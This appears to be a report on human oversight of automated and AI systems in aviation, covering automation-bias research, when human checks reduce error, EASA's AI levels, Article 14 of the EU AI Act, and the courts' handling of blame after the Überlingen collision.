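The comparison with 65% is misleading because the students' figure counts only occasions when the prompt was wrong, while the 560 pathology assessments include many in which the AI gave good advice or the expert already agreed with it. The experts also corrected 29 wrong judgements because of the AI's advice, but they would have done slightly better on this question if they had never changed their minds.

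Expertise seems to help people catch automation errors, but it is not always enough. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks that suited their work. Several of the nine used online workers, who had little reason to review the advice carefully. But Mosier's airline pilots showed the bias even though they were experts doing something close to their own job.

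People also catch some kinds of error more readily than others. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. Sometimes the code was correct, sometimes it visibly failed a check, and sometimes it passed the checks but contained a hidden defect. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Some saw evidence of a defect and misread it. In aviation, this would be like responding well to a disconnection warning but failing to notice that a plausible plan is based on one wrong number.

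### When a human check lowers total error

A monitor who catches most of the automation's errors may still do harm by overriding good decisions, while one who misses most errors may be useful. If automation makes one wrong decision in 1,000, it makes 100 errors over 100,000 decisions. A monitor who catches and corrects 40% of them leaves 60, and one who catches 80% leaves 20. But each monitor also sees the 99,900 good decisions and sometimes overrides one by mistake, which the table counts as an error.

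| Good decisions wrongly overridden | Total errors if the monitor catches 40% | Total errors if the monitor catches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 20 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 80 | 40 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 160 | 120 |
| 1 in 200 | 560 | 520 |

Without a monitor the total is 100, so both monitors make things worse in the last two rows. In general, the check lowers the number of errors if:

catch rate × error rate > wrong-override rate × (1 − error rate)

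The monitor who catches 40% of errors breaks even at about one wrong override per 2,500 good decisions, and the one who catches 80% at about one per 1,250. If the automation were wrong once in ten decisions, the first monitor could wrongly override one good decision in 23 and still be slightly better than no monitor. As automation improves, monitors have to wrongly override a much smaller share of good decisions to be useful.

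Harm matters more than the number of errors. Suppose the monitor wrongly overrides one good decision in 200, but each uncaught error does 50 times as much harm as a needless override, which perhaps only delays a flight. If a needless override counts as one unit of harm, the automation alone causes 5,000 units. Adding the monitor who catches 40% of errors reduces this to about 3,500, and adding the one who catches 80% reduces it to about 1,500. At this override rate, the first monitor reduces total harm if an uncaught error is more than about 12.5 times as harmful as a needless override, and the second does if it is more than about six times as harmful. In a TCAS encounter, however, wrongly refusing an advisory can be as deadly as following a bad one.

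Telling a monitor to be more suspicious may not help. In signal detection theory, the standard model of such judgements, a person intervenes when the signs of trouble pass some threshold. A lower threshold catches more errors but causes more false alarms. Suppose an automated system makes 100,000 decisions, 100 of them wrong, and the monitor catches 40% of the errors and wrongly overrides one good decision in 5,000. This leaves 80 errors in total, made up of 60 she missed and 20 she introduced. In the simplest version of the model, she could catch 80% by lowering her threshold, but she would then wrongly override about one good decision in 140, and the total would rise to roughly 740. To catch 80% without the extra false alarms, she would need better information, more time or more skill.

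In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, including medical images, online reviews and news headlines. People kept a correct answer 80% of the time when the AI disagreed, but switched from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one only 34% of the time.

The second situation was more common. In 1,000 typical cases, the AI would be right in about 210 disagreements with people and wrong in 130. People would wrongly reject its advice about 139 times and wrongly accept it about 26 times, for a total of 165 errors. If they deferred to the AI in every disagreement, they would make only 130. These are averages, and in some of the datasets people with advice beat the AI alone. They also did better with its advice than without it.

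### Can a human check make a bad system acceptable?

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask, and that promising human oversight can make it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm. If the algorithm then causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistake. Similarly, Boeing's reliance on pilots to counter MCAS made a weak design look safer on paper.

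Green wants institutions to take on more of the burden. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. In a policy brief on the EU's planned AI Act, Walter (2023) similarly wanted human monitors only where they had proved effective for the specific case. Walter criticized the Act for ignoring errors in human supervision, though the draft included a provision that overseers stay aware of automation bias.

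Much of the evidence comes from people with no training and little at stake, whereas controllers are trained and could lose their licences. That difference is a reason to test controllers rather than assume they will do well. One could also argue that a weak check is worthwhile when the errors it catches are serious enough, as with the monitor who catches 40%. This is compatible with Green's demand for evidence, because an agency would need evidence to know what share of errors its monitor catches.

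Automation errors may be too rare at work to measure how many a monitor catches. If one decision in 1,000 is wrong, researchers need about 100,000 decisions to see 100 errors, and nobody may notice the ones that both the automation and the monitor got wrong. Simulators largely solve this, since researchers can insert the errors themselves. Aviation is better placed than most government offices to do what Green asks.

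The need for someone to answer for the decision can also justify keeping a person in the role. But an engineer who counts her as a safety barrier, for example by assuming that she will catch 80% of errors, still needs evidence that she does.

### Which remedies work

Ordinary training has a poor record of helping people catch automation errors. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency and that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. More specific training has done somewhat better. In a 2000 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues taught students about automation bias, and the students then followed fewer wrong prompts but missed just as many events when no prompt appeared.

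The same experiment compared people working alone with crews of two, and the crews did no better. This suggests that a second person may not catch what the first misses, at least when both rely on the same automation. A second pilot is still useful for other reasons, such as taking over if the first loses consciousness.

Reducing workload helps more clearly. Parasuraman's volunteers had no trouble catching failures when they had nothing else to do, but few controllers or pilots work under those conditions. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure made pathology experts' mistakes larger when they abandoned correct judgements, but it didn't make them do so more often.

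Another way to keep people attentive is to have them do the task manually from time to time. Bainbridge had suggested letting operators take manual control for a short time in each shift. In 1996, Parasuraman and colleagues reported an experiment in which people took over an automated monitoring task for ten minutes and then returned it to the automation. They were better at catching failures afterwards. An airline that encourages hand flying on quiet days may get a similar benefit and may also help its pilots keep their flying skills. But Casner's results suggest that pilots should also practise navigating and diagnosing faults, because those skills faded more than their control skills.

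Asking people to decide before they see the advice also looks promising. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues reported that several ways of making people think first reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations did, although participants liked the most effective versions least.

Berger and colleagues go further and keep the first person from seeing the AI's answer. If the person and the AI independently agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. In all ten datasets, this scheme was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The weakest decision-makers gained most. The scheme did worse than advice with explanations in three comparisons, all from a study of fake hotel reviews in which people on their own were barely more accurate than chance.

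These results come from combining decisions that people had already made, so no team has yet had to work this way under pressure. The scheme also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. A centre planning tomorrow's traffic could perhaps have time for that, but a pilot with five seconds to respond to TCAS would not. The second person rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47% of the time, and the gain comes from accepting its right answers more often.

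Bainbridge warned against deliberately making a working system fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it and might do all the work themselves as well as checking the computer. Introducing failures in training avoids this problem. In a 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner and colleagues, people who experienced failures of a diagnostic aid during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards than people who had only heard that it could fail. Some of those who had experienced failures still followed a wrong diagnosis.

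Another way to run drills at work comes from airport security, where screening machines can insert fake images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and notify the screener afterwards. This might help because people miss more targets when targets are rare. In laboratory studies by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed about 30% of targets when they appeared in 1% of images, but only 7% when they appeared in half. In later work, short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback improved detection when targets became rare again. However, much of the improvement came from people being more willing to report a target, which also increases false alarms, so a control room that copied the method would need to count needless overrides as well.

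Monitors also need a reason to care about the work. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with students. The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their corrections changed anything. A filter that let them choose which conversations to review made the work more interesting, and they liked being able to share cases with each other. Neither feature removed their doubts about whether the work mattered. The study did not measure whether the tutors caught more errors.

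In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to people who approve an AI agent's actions so often that they stop reading them. They recommend rotating overseers, training them to recognise fatigue and adding pauses at important decisions. Air traffic control already rotates its staff and limits their hours, but fatigue rules alone would not have helped the volunteers who stopped checking after 20 minutes.

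## European rules for human authority over AI in aviation

The EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence in force since August 2024, mentions automation bias in an article on human oversight. The Act doesn't impose its oversight duties directly on aircraft manufacturers or control centres. The duties will apply to them only once the European Commission and EASA write them into aviation rules, which they haven't finished doing. EASA is also writing its own specifications for AI in cockpits, control rooms and drones.

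### EASA's levels

EASA classifies AI systems by how they divide work and authority with the person using them. The scheme comes from EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) and the concept papers that followed, which guide companies until binding rules exist. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) describes four main levels, from 0 to 3. In *Navigating the Runway*, a trade-press article published by Halldale, Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, explains how Level 3 is split in two.

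The table combines these descriptions. The examples for Levels 1A to 2B come from *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, on the drone-industry site 120mAGL. The other examples and the last column are this report's own. A "gate" is a person who must act before anything happens, and a "switch" is a person who can stop something that would otherwise happen by default.

| Level | What the AI does | Example | The person's role |
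|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects or analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Estimating an airline's emissions from flight records | Neither |
| 1A | Improves the information a person has | AI-enhanced weather radar | Gate |
| 1B | Helps a person choose | Suggesting a better route | Gate |
| 2A | Decides and acts as the person directs | Autopilot adjustments under supervision | Gate for the instruction, switch for what follows |
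| 2B | Decides and acts on tasks it shares with the person | Managing several air traffic control tasks | Mostly a switch |
| 3A | Decides and acts, but a person can override it | A cargo drone that alerts a distant supervisor | Switch |
| 3B | Decides and acts, and nobody can override it | A drone landing itself after losing its radio link | Neither |

EASA's concept paper of March 2024 distinguishes Level 2A, "cooperation", from Level 2B, "collaboration". In cooperation, the system helps the user reach her own goal, and the tasks are divided in advance. In collaboration, the user and the system pursue a shared goal and can reassign tasks as they go. A controller working at Level 2B might begin the hour handling every climbing aircraft and end it handling only the ones near a storm. She would then have to track which flights are hers as well as where they are.

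The levels describe how much authority a person has, but not whether they can use it. A controller who has to approve headings faster than she can read them is still using a Level 1B system. An AI version of TCAS would also be Level 1B because a pilot has to move the controls, even though procedures require pilots to obey it. A lower level therefore doesn't guarantee more human judgement. EASA seems to recognise this, since it warns in its 2026 paper that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

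In 2024 EASA aimed to put Level 2 into practice around 2035, and did not expect autonomous systems in commercial aviation until after 2050. It based the later date on the AI technology of the time, which has since improved quickly. But companies also have to produce evidence that a regulator will accept, and that may well take longer than building the system.

### What the 2025 proposal covers

EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal is meant to prepare for requirements on AI assistance and human-AI teams, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). Until then, EASA had handled such systems case by case. For example, it issued a special condition, an extra requirement for a novel design, in *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* (2022) because its specifications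 for small aeroplanes did not adequately cover whether an AI system can explain its output.

The proposal contains a set of detailed specifications, called DS.AI, for every branch of aviation. They cover Levels 1 and 2 only. 120mAGL lists four exclusions:

- systems whose failure could be catastrophic
- systems that go on learning while in use
- hybrid AI, which mixes several techniques, where the safety impact is high
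- AI tools that verify other work without an independent human check

Within that scope, a company has to rate each hazard's severity from H1 (deaths) to H5 (no effect) and estimate how likely it is. Severity and likelihood together determine an assurance level, which sets how much evidence the company must produce. Automated taxiing, which Boeing has studied with EASA, might fall in the middle of the scale.

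Much of this evidence concerns how the developers built the system, because testing alone can't show that a failure is rare enough. In the proposal, "extremely improbable" means less than once in a billion operating hours. To be 95% confident that a system meets that limit, an engineer would have to run it for about three billion hours without a failure. Nobody can test any software for that long, but developers of ordinary software can trace each part of the code to a written requirement. A trained model gets its behaviour from data, so EASA wants proof that the developers chose, labelled and checked the data properly.

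The exclusion for catastrophic failures is sensible, but a company could avoid it by assuming, as Boeing did with MCAS, that pilots will respond quickly. EASA would have to test that assumption before accepting the company's hazard classification.

### What designers owe the user

The proposal's section on human-centred design, DS.AI.170, covers explanation, a shared understanding of the situation, task allocation and error management. The 2024 concept paper describes EASA's intentions more fully, though it is guidance, not law.

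EASA wants a Level 2 system to ask the user for a cross-check before it acts on any decision that procedures require a person to validate. The system should also be able to propose or accept a new division of tasks, and to detect when the user is making a poor decision under time pressure, then alert and assist the user. Such a system might have alerted the copilot of Air France 447 that he was holding the aircraft in a stall. It might also have added one more alarm to a cockpit that already had too many, and he would have had to decide whether to believe it.

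EASA's 2026 paper includes "override and recovery" in the human role, along with training, responsibility and alerting. Recovery is a useful addition, because an override can work and still come too late, as on Ethiopian 302. To demonstrate recovery, a designer would need to show what state the aircraft is in after an override and whether an ordinary crew can fly it from there.

EASA's requirement for "operational explainability" covers the information a user needs while working, at a level of detail that suits the situation. The explanation for a suggested route could be one line stating that the route avoids a storm and adds four minutes. A traffic manager planning tomorrow's flights could take in much more, including which inputs mattered and the software's confidence level, while a pilot with five seconds to respond could take in almost nothing.

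For handovers, EASA relies on the operational domain, the conditions a system is designed for. A landing aid trained on clear days and light rain should detect heavy snow and warn the crew before they rely on it. Under the concept paper, a system that fails should diagnose the fault, tell the user, propose a solution and help carry it out. That is far better than the string of unconnected messages on Air France 447, but it depends on the system detecting its own failure. The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots' unions, told Halldale that an AI system at the limits of its domain may stop giving answers or may make one up without warning.

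In a survey of aviation professionals that EASA (2025) published, respondents gave eight hypothetical uses of AI an average acceptance score of 4.4 out of 7, and about two-thirds rejected at least one. Many feared that people would lose knowledge and skills as AI took over tasks. EASA treats training as part of the human role, but a course on how to use the AI does little to maintain the skills that the AI replaces.

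### Level 3 and the absent user

On 3 June 2026 EASA released a proposed third issue of its concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. EASA (2026) describes it as the last concept paper planned under the roadmap. The draft adds symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and knowledge, and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. It also explores Level 3, where the user may be elsewhere during the operation or not present at all.

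If nobody is present, most of the duties about explanation and handover no longer serve anyone. More then depends on what EASA calls safety risk mitigation. According to mefby.vercel.app's essay *EASA AI Concept Paper*, this part of the framework manages the dangers of automation that runs with little or no direct human oversight. Humans exercise authority at this level mainly by setting limits beforehand.

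EASA's paper for Asian and Pacific regulators suggests questions they can ask companies. One, probably the most useful line in the document, is whether the expected human role is realistic "in normal and abnormal operations". Another is who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation, which the paper does not answer.

### The pilots' objection and the second proposal

In its main criticism, the ECA told Halldale that "human operators must remain the sole decision-making authority" and warned against rules that anyone could read as giving AI even limited operational authority. Level 2 gives AI such authority, since a Level 2 system makes some decisions automatically while a person oversees it.

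Read literally, the pilots' demand would go further than present practice, because autopilots already change mode by themselves and an Airbus autopilot can fly a TCAS manoeuvre unless the pilot disconnects it. But those systems follow rules that engineers wrote and can inspect. The ECA considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical work because nobody can follow how they reach a decision, and it wants AI to meet the same standards as any other aircraft system. EASA agrees in its 2026 paper that AI cannot lower safety expectations. The two disagree over whether evidence about data, training and testing can replace an understanding of how the model works inside. On the more dangerous functions, the pilots currently have the better case, which EASA partly concedes through its exclusions.

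Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, notes that EASA sets objectives for developers but that no regulatory guidelines specify the tools and methods for meeting them. This leaves room for new methods. It also means that two companies could meet the same objective with evidence of very different quality, and an inspector would have little basis for comparing it.

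DS.AI also needs to be legally linked to the rules that companies already follow. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to link the generic specifications to the regulations for each branch of aviation. The project's terms of reference list the regulations on aircrew, controllers' licences, air traffic services and aerodromes among those to amend. In September 2026, EASA's list of recent work included the first proposal and the new concept paper but no second proposal. Until the links exist, a company can use DS.AI to see what EASA is likely to ask for, and EASA can still impose special conditions on particular designs.

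### Article 14, clause by clause

DS.AI responds to Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, which sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including human oversight in Article 14. If Article 14 applied directly to software that suggests headings to a controller, the company that develops the software would be the "provider" under the Act, and the control centre that uses it would be the "deployer".

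Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design the software so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, the oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Foreseeable misuse would include a controller clicking "accept" without reading.

Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build measures into the software, where technically feasible, or identify measures for the control centre to put in place. For example, the provider might build in a button that rejects a suggested heading, and specify the maximum number of suggestions a controller should handle per hour.

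Paragraph 4 contains the details. The provider must supply the system in a way that enables the overseer to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- (b) remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias
- (c) interpret the output correctly
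- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- (e) intervene, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

In a control room, point (d) is straightforward until the heading has gone to the pilot. After that, the controller can't reverse the output, but she can issue a new clearance. Point (e) suits a factory robot much better than an aircraft. A robot arm is usually safe once it stops moving, but an aircraft has to keep flying, and a controller who switches off software that is handling 15 flights must still manage those flights. In aviation, a "safe state" has to be one in which a person or a backup system can carry on.

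Paragraph 5 applies only to remote biometric identification, such as software that picks faces out of a crowd. It requires at least two competent people to verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. No similar rule applies to an air traffic control clearance, where waiting for a second person's approval could be dangerous.

### Being aware of a bias

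Article 14 of the Act requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but a person can be aware of a bias and still have it. VDE, a German association of electrical engineers, overstates the requirement by including "prevention of automation bias" in its summary of the article.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier examine this clause and ask what happens when a law borrows a concept from psychology. Their first concern is that the Act makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of the bias, while the deployer controls much of what causes it. The provider of the heading software decides how the screen looks, but the control centre determines how many aircraft a controller handles, how long her shift lasts and whether her manager complains when she rejects suggestions.

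They also doubt that authorities could enforce the duty. Suppose a controller accepts a wrong heading from the software and two aircraft come too close. To blame automation bias, an investigator would have to show that she relied too much on the software rather than reaching the same wrong conclusion herself, that the provider had failed to make her aware of the bias, and that awareness would have changed what she did. This is almost impossible to establish from a single incident. Researchers can compare people with and without the advice over several hundred simulated decisions, but that measures the bias in a group, not in a particular controller's decision.

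Laux and Ruschemeier question whether the Act should regulate the risk of automation bias instead of only requiring awareness of it. They propose that the technical standards for the Act refer to current research on automation bias and on how people work with AI. The requirements could then improve with the evidence, without a new law each time. The experiments by Skitka and colleagues suggest that the clause is too weak, because teaching people about the bias reduced only one kind of error. The clause is also too narrow, because it mentions only excessive reliance, and people also wrongly reject good advice.

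### Logs and overseers

Article 12, also in Section 2, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risky situations and allow the provider and deployer to monitor the system. The Act lists what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, where it must include the identity of the people who verified the result. An air traffic control log could therefore satisfy Article 12 by recording that the software proposed a heading at 14:03 and sent it at 14:04, but not who was at the desk.

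Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it seems to present a risk, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. These duties deal with much of what Laux and Ruschemeier find missing from Article 14, but they don't mention automation bias. Their place in Section 3 of the chapter matters for aviation because the Act's link to aviation law refers only to Section 2.

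### How the Act reaches aviation

Annex I of the Act lists products that already have their own EU safety laws, in two sections. The high-risk duties will apply directly to products in Section A, such as lifts and toys. Aviation is in Section B, in an entry worded around drones. Almost none of the Act's provisions apply to high-risk systems in Section B products, which are governed instead by the products' own laws. Neither section makes an air traffic control centre directly subject to Article 14.

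Article 108 of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 108*) links the Act to aviation by amending the Basic Regulation, the EU's main law on civil aviation safety. The Commission adopts detailed rules under the Basic Regulation. When those rules concern AI systems that are "safety components", the requirements of Section 2 of the AI Act "shall be taken into account". This duty has applied to the Commission since 27 July 2026. Manufacturers and control centres have rules to comply with only after EASA has drafted them and the Commission has adopted them.

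"Taken into account" is a fairly weak phrase. It lets the Commission adapt a requirement to aviation, for instance by replacing the "stop" button with a control suited to an aircraft in flight. It might also let the Commission consider a requirement and then adopt a much milder one. A controller who thinks her centre's software is impossible to oversee can't rely on Article 14 against her employer and would have to use aviation rules, which so far contain few provisions written for AI.

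Article 108 had amended six articles of the Basic Regulation, on airworthiness, air traffic management and drones. The Digital Omnibus on AI (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) added the same duty to seven more, on the training and testing of aircrew, air operations, aerodromes, and the licensing and training of controllers. Lawmakers called this a "technical correction", but without it the Act would have influenced the rules for the machines and not the rules for the people who are supposed to oversee them.

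The Omnibus also changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of assistance, efficiency, automation or convenience do not qualify. Software that suggests headings to a controller clearly qualifies, since a wrong heading could cause a collision. A planning tool like SMART would be a harder case if a European centre bought one. Its provider could describe it as a way to reduce delays, but a bad plan can give controllers more traffic than they can safely handle. The failure test ought to cover such a tool, provided someone considers the effects of a bad plan when applying it.

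The same law postponed the high-risk duties for other sectors, to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for Section A products. Neither date applies to aviation, and Article 108 sets no deadline for the Commission's rules.

### The American approach

In its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the FAA says it prefers to work within existing aviation rules, start with low-risk uses and learn from them before moving on. The existing rules include those on system safety and on equipment that pilots can understand and correct. Where a design is too novel for them, the FAA can impose special conditions, much as EASA did in 2022.

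The agencies are close on several technical points. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which changes in use and needs a different kind of assurance. EASA currently excludes systems that learn in operation. Both agencies also look to the standards that a joint committee of the American SAE and the European EUROCAE has been developing.

EASA and the FAA differ most in how they describe the human's relationship to AI. EASA writes of human-AI teaming and shared awareness of the situation. One of the FAA's principles is to avoid personification by treating AI as a tool and keeping people's responsibilities separate from the requirements on the system. The FAA's language is better for accountability, because software can't answer for an accident as a human teammate can. EASA's language has some practical use, since a controller who shares tasks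 with software has to coordinate with it, and a designer who thinks of the software only as a tool may forget that.

The FAA both regulates aviation and runs American air traffic control, so it is the buyer, operator and safety authority for SMART. A separate office within the FAA oversees air traffic services, but in Europe a control centre needs a certificate from an authority that does not run it. The European arrangement makes it easier for someone outside the centre to demand evidence and refuse approval, which is roughly what Congressman Beyer wanted for SMART.

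### What an inspector could verify

An inspector can quickly check compliance with some of these duties, while others only describe what lawmakers hope will happen. The table lists the duties in Articles 12, 14 and 26 as if aviation rules had adopted them all.

| Duty | What an inspector could check | What she couldn't settle that way |
|---|---|---|
| Override and stop | Whether the control works, how long it takes, and the state it leaves the aircraft or traffic in | Whether people will know when to use it |
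| Logs | Whether the system records the events and keeps them | Whether anyone thought about the decision |
| Competent and authorised overseers | Licences, rosters, and a written power to refuse | Whether refusing is safe for their careers |
| Explanation | Whether it appears in time and reflects what the model did | Whether a tired user understands it |
| Awareness of automation bias | Training records and warnings on the screen | Whether people rely on the system any less |
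| Effective oversight | How many inserted errors people catch in a simulator | How many are enough |

The duty in the last row matters most, but Article 14 doesn't specify how well it must be performed. A centre could meet every other requirement in the table and still have controllers who miss most of the software's errors. In *TechDispatch 2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, warned that organisations and the public may wrongly assume that human operators will always notice and correct anomalies. It added that rules based on simple assumptions about oversight can leave providers and deployers with unclear duties.

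Regulators could turn the last row into a test with fairly modest resources. Suppose a centre inserts 100 wrong headings among several thousand good ones in simulator sessions, with normal staffing and traffic, and its controllers catch 80. The true catch rate is then probably between about 70% and 87%, if the simulated errors resemble real ones. Measuring this rate is far easier than showing that software fails less than once in a billion hours. Regulators could use the same sessions to measure how often controllers reject good headings.

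EASA would still have to choose the pass mark, which should depend on how often the software errs and what happens when nobody notices. A centre could accept a lower catch rate for a tool that mostly saves fuel than for software that sends clearances by itself. EASA's second proposal would be a natural place to require such figures, because it will deal with particular branches of aviation, and a regulator can describe the consequences of a bad heading much more easily than those of a bad "output".

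## Records, named roles and blame after accidents

After an accident, investigators rely on recordings and on rules about who held which job to find out what a particular controller did. A simulator test can't show this, though it can show how many bad headings a centre's controllers usually catch. Courts then use much of the same material to decide who should be held responsible, and they have reached very different conclusions in similar cases.

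### What the recorders keep

An airliner carries two crash-resistant recorders. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as speed, control positions and autopilot modes for at least the last 25 hours. The cockpit voice recorder stores radio calls, the pilots' speech and background sound in the cockpit, but many keep only the last two hours. When a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 over Oregon in January 2024, nobody cut the power to the voice recorder in time after the landing, and it recorded over the whole emergency. Europe has required 25 hours of sound on large airliners built since 2021, and the US Congress ordered a similar change in 2024.

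For two years after Air France 447 crashed, investigators had neither of its flight recorders. According to Insurance Journal's *French Court Clears Air France, Airbus Over Rio-Paris Plane Crash* (2023), their only clues to the cause were coded alerts the aircraft had sent to ground engineers, which were more detailed than what the cockpit display showed the pilots.

After searchers found the recorders in 2011, investigators could time each pull on the stick, but they couldn't see everything the pilots had seen. The data recorder stored the airspeed shown on the left-hand display, while the copilot who was flying sat on the right. It also didn't store the position of the flight director's crossbars, which is partly why the BEA could say only that the crossbars had probably influenced him. The bureau asked regulators to require recordings of the right-hand airspeed and the crossbars' position,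 and a camera to film the whole instrument panel. Pilots' unions have long opposed cockpit cameras because they fear leaks and punishment.

### Who was at the desk

Control centres record radio calls, telephone lines and radar data, which ICAO requires them to keep for at least 30 days. ICAO also requires them to record conversation around each workstation with microphones and to keep at least the last 24 hours. The BFU had asked for these microphones after the Überlingen collision.

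A controller signs on when she takes over a position, so the centre can tell who was responsible for a sector at any minute. The outgoing controller first briefs her on the traffic, the weather and any faulty equipment, and she then states that she has the position. Pilots use a similar exchange to hand over the controls, saying "you have control" and "I have control". These phrases prevent confusion and leave a record, provided people use them. On Air France 447, one copilot took the controls back without saying so.

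Written records can also name the wrong person. According to *T154 / B752, en-route, Uberlingen Germany, 2002*, in the online aviation safety library SKYbrary, investigators considered the instructor in the Tupolev's right-hand seat to be its commander, contrary to the flight's paperwork.

### A log entry for automated advice

None of these records would show why a controller accepted a software recommendation. A useful log would need to record what the software proposed, what the controller could see and what else she was doing. The table gives an invented log entry for a suggested turn.

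| What to record | Invented entry | What an investigator could check |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 14:03:10: turn flight 212 right by 20 degrees; must start by 14:05:00 | How long she had to decide |
| Software and data | Version 4.2; radar and wind data from 14:03:08 | Whether the data were wrong |
| Alternatives | Climb flight 212; turn flight 486 left | Whether the software had a better option |
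| Screen | New heading and "resolves conflict"; storm display off | Whether she could have seen a storm ahead |
| Person and powers | Controller 0417, signed on at 13:30; could accept, edit or reject | Who decided, and what she could change |
| Workload | 14 aircraft; three other proposals waiting; on the radio until 14:03:12 | Whether she had time to read it |
| Response | Accepted at 14:03:14 without opening the details | Whether she acted, and how quickly |
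| Default | Nothing sent without a response | What her silence would have meant |
| Result | Sent at 14:03:15; pilot agreed at 14:03:31; turn began at 14:03:40 | When she could last have stopped it |

A log might show that a controller accepted a turn suggested by the software four seconds after it appeared, and that she was talking for two of those seconds. Investigators could not tell from the log alone whether she accepted it carelessly or had spotted the conflict a minute earlier and already chosen the same turn.

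Asking the controller afterwards is of limited help, since airline pilots in Mosier's study sincerely remembered warning signs that had never appeared. Making her type a reason for every acceptance would take time, and she would soon be repeating a stock phrase. A centre could instead ask controllers to enter their own solution before seeing the software's in a small sample of cases during quiet periods. This would show how often they independently reach the same solution as the software, though it wouldn't explain any particular acceptance. The logs that Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires could omit most of the information in the table.

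### Überlingen in three countries' courts

In August 2006 Swiss prosecutors charged eight employees of Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, with negligent manslaughter. SKYbrary's *B752/T154, Skyguide, Uberlingen Germany, 2002* (2022) lists them by role, including three managers, the leader of the maintenance project and the controller who had been resting. The controller who had been at the desk was not charged because a father whose family died in the collision had killed him in 2004.

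In September 2007, a court in Bülach, near Zurich, gave the three managers suspended one-year prison sentences and the project leader a suspended fine of 13,500 francs. The project leader had been on leave that night but had failed to tell neighbouring centres about the work on the telephone lines, according to Contissa, Sartor and colleagues (2012) in *Liabilities and automation in aviation*. The court acquitted the other four, partly because working with a single controller was common practice in light traffic. Nobody appealed.

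The managers had blamed the controllers, but the judge said none of them could hide behind "the idea that another person could have prevented the disaster", The Irish Times' *Air traffic managers convicted over 2002 collision* reported. Prosecutors did not charge Skyguide's chief executive, on the grounds that he hadn't known about the conditions in the control room and had no "direct responsibility". That reasoning is awkward because it gives executives an incentive not to find out how their company staffs the night shift.

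In July 2006 a civil court in Konstanz held Germany liable to Bashkirian Airlines, which owned the Tupolev. The collision happened in German airspace, and the court found that Germany had never validly transferred control of that airspace to Switzerland (DW's *Germany Found Responsible for 2002 Mid-Air Collision* (2006)). The two countries had relied on technical letters of agreement, which nobody with the power to bind either state had signed. Germany appealed, then settled with the airline in 2013 before a higher court ruled on the point. The Konstanz court also rejected a claim by Skyguide's insurer that the Russian crew was partly to blame, according to Expatica's *German court rejects airline blame in 2002 crash* (2008).

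In Spain, victims' families sued Honeywell and ACSS, the makers of the Tupolev's TCAS. A Barcelona court found in 2010 that the pilot's guide hadn't made clear that TCAS took priority over a controller's instructions, and awarded about $10.5 million for 30 deaths. In 2012 an appeal court held the two companies "exclusively and fully liable", partly because of the logic for reversing advisories (Starrantino and Finocchiaro (2012), in *The Überlingen Case*). Spain's Supreme Court also held them liable (Tribunal Supremo, *Sentencia 649/2014* (2015)).

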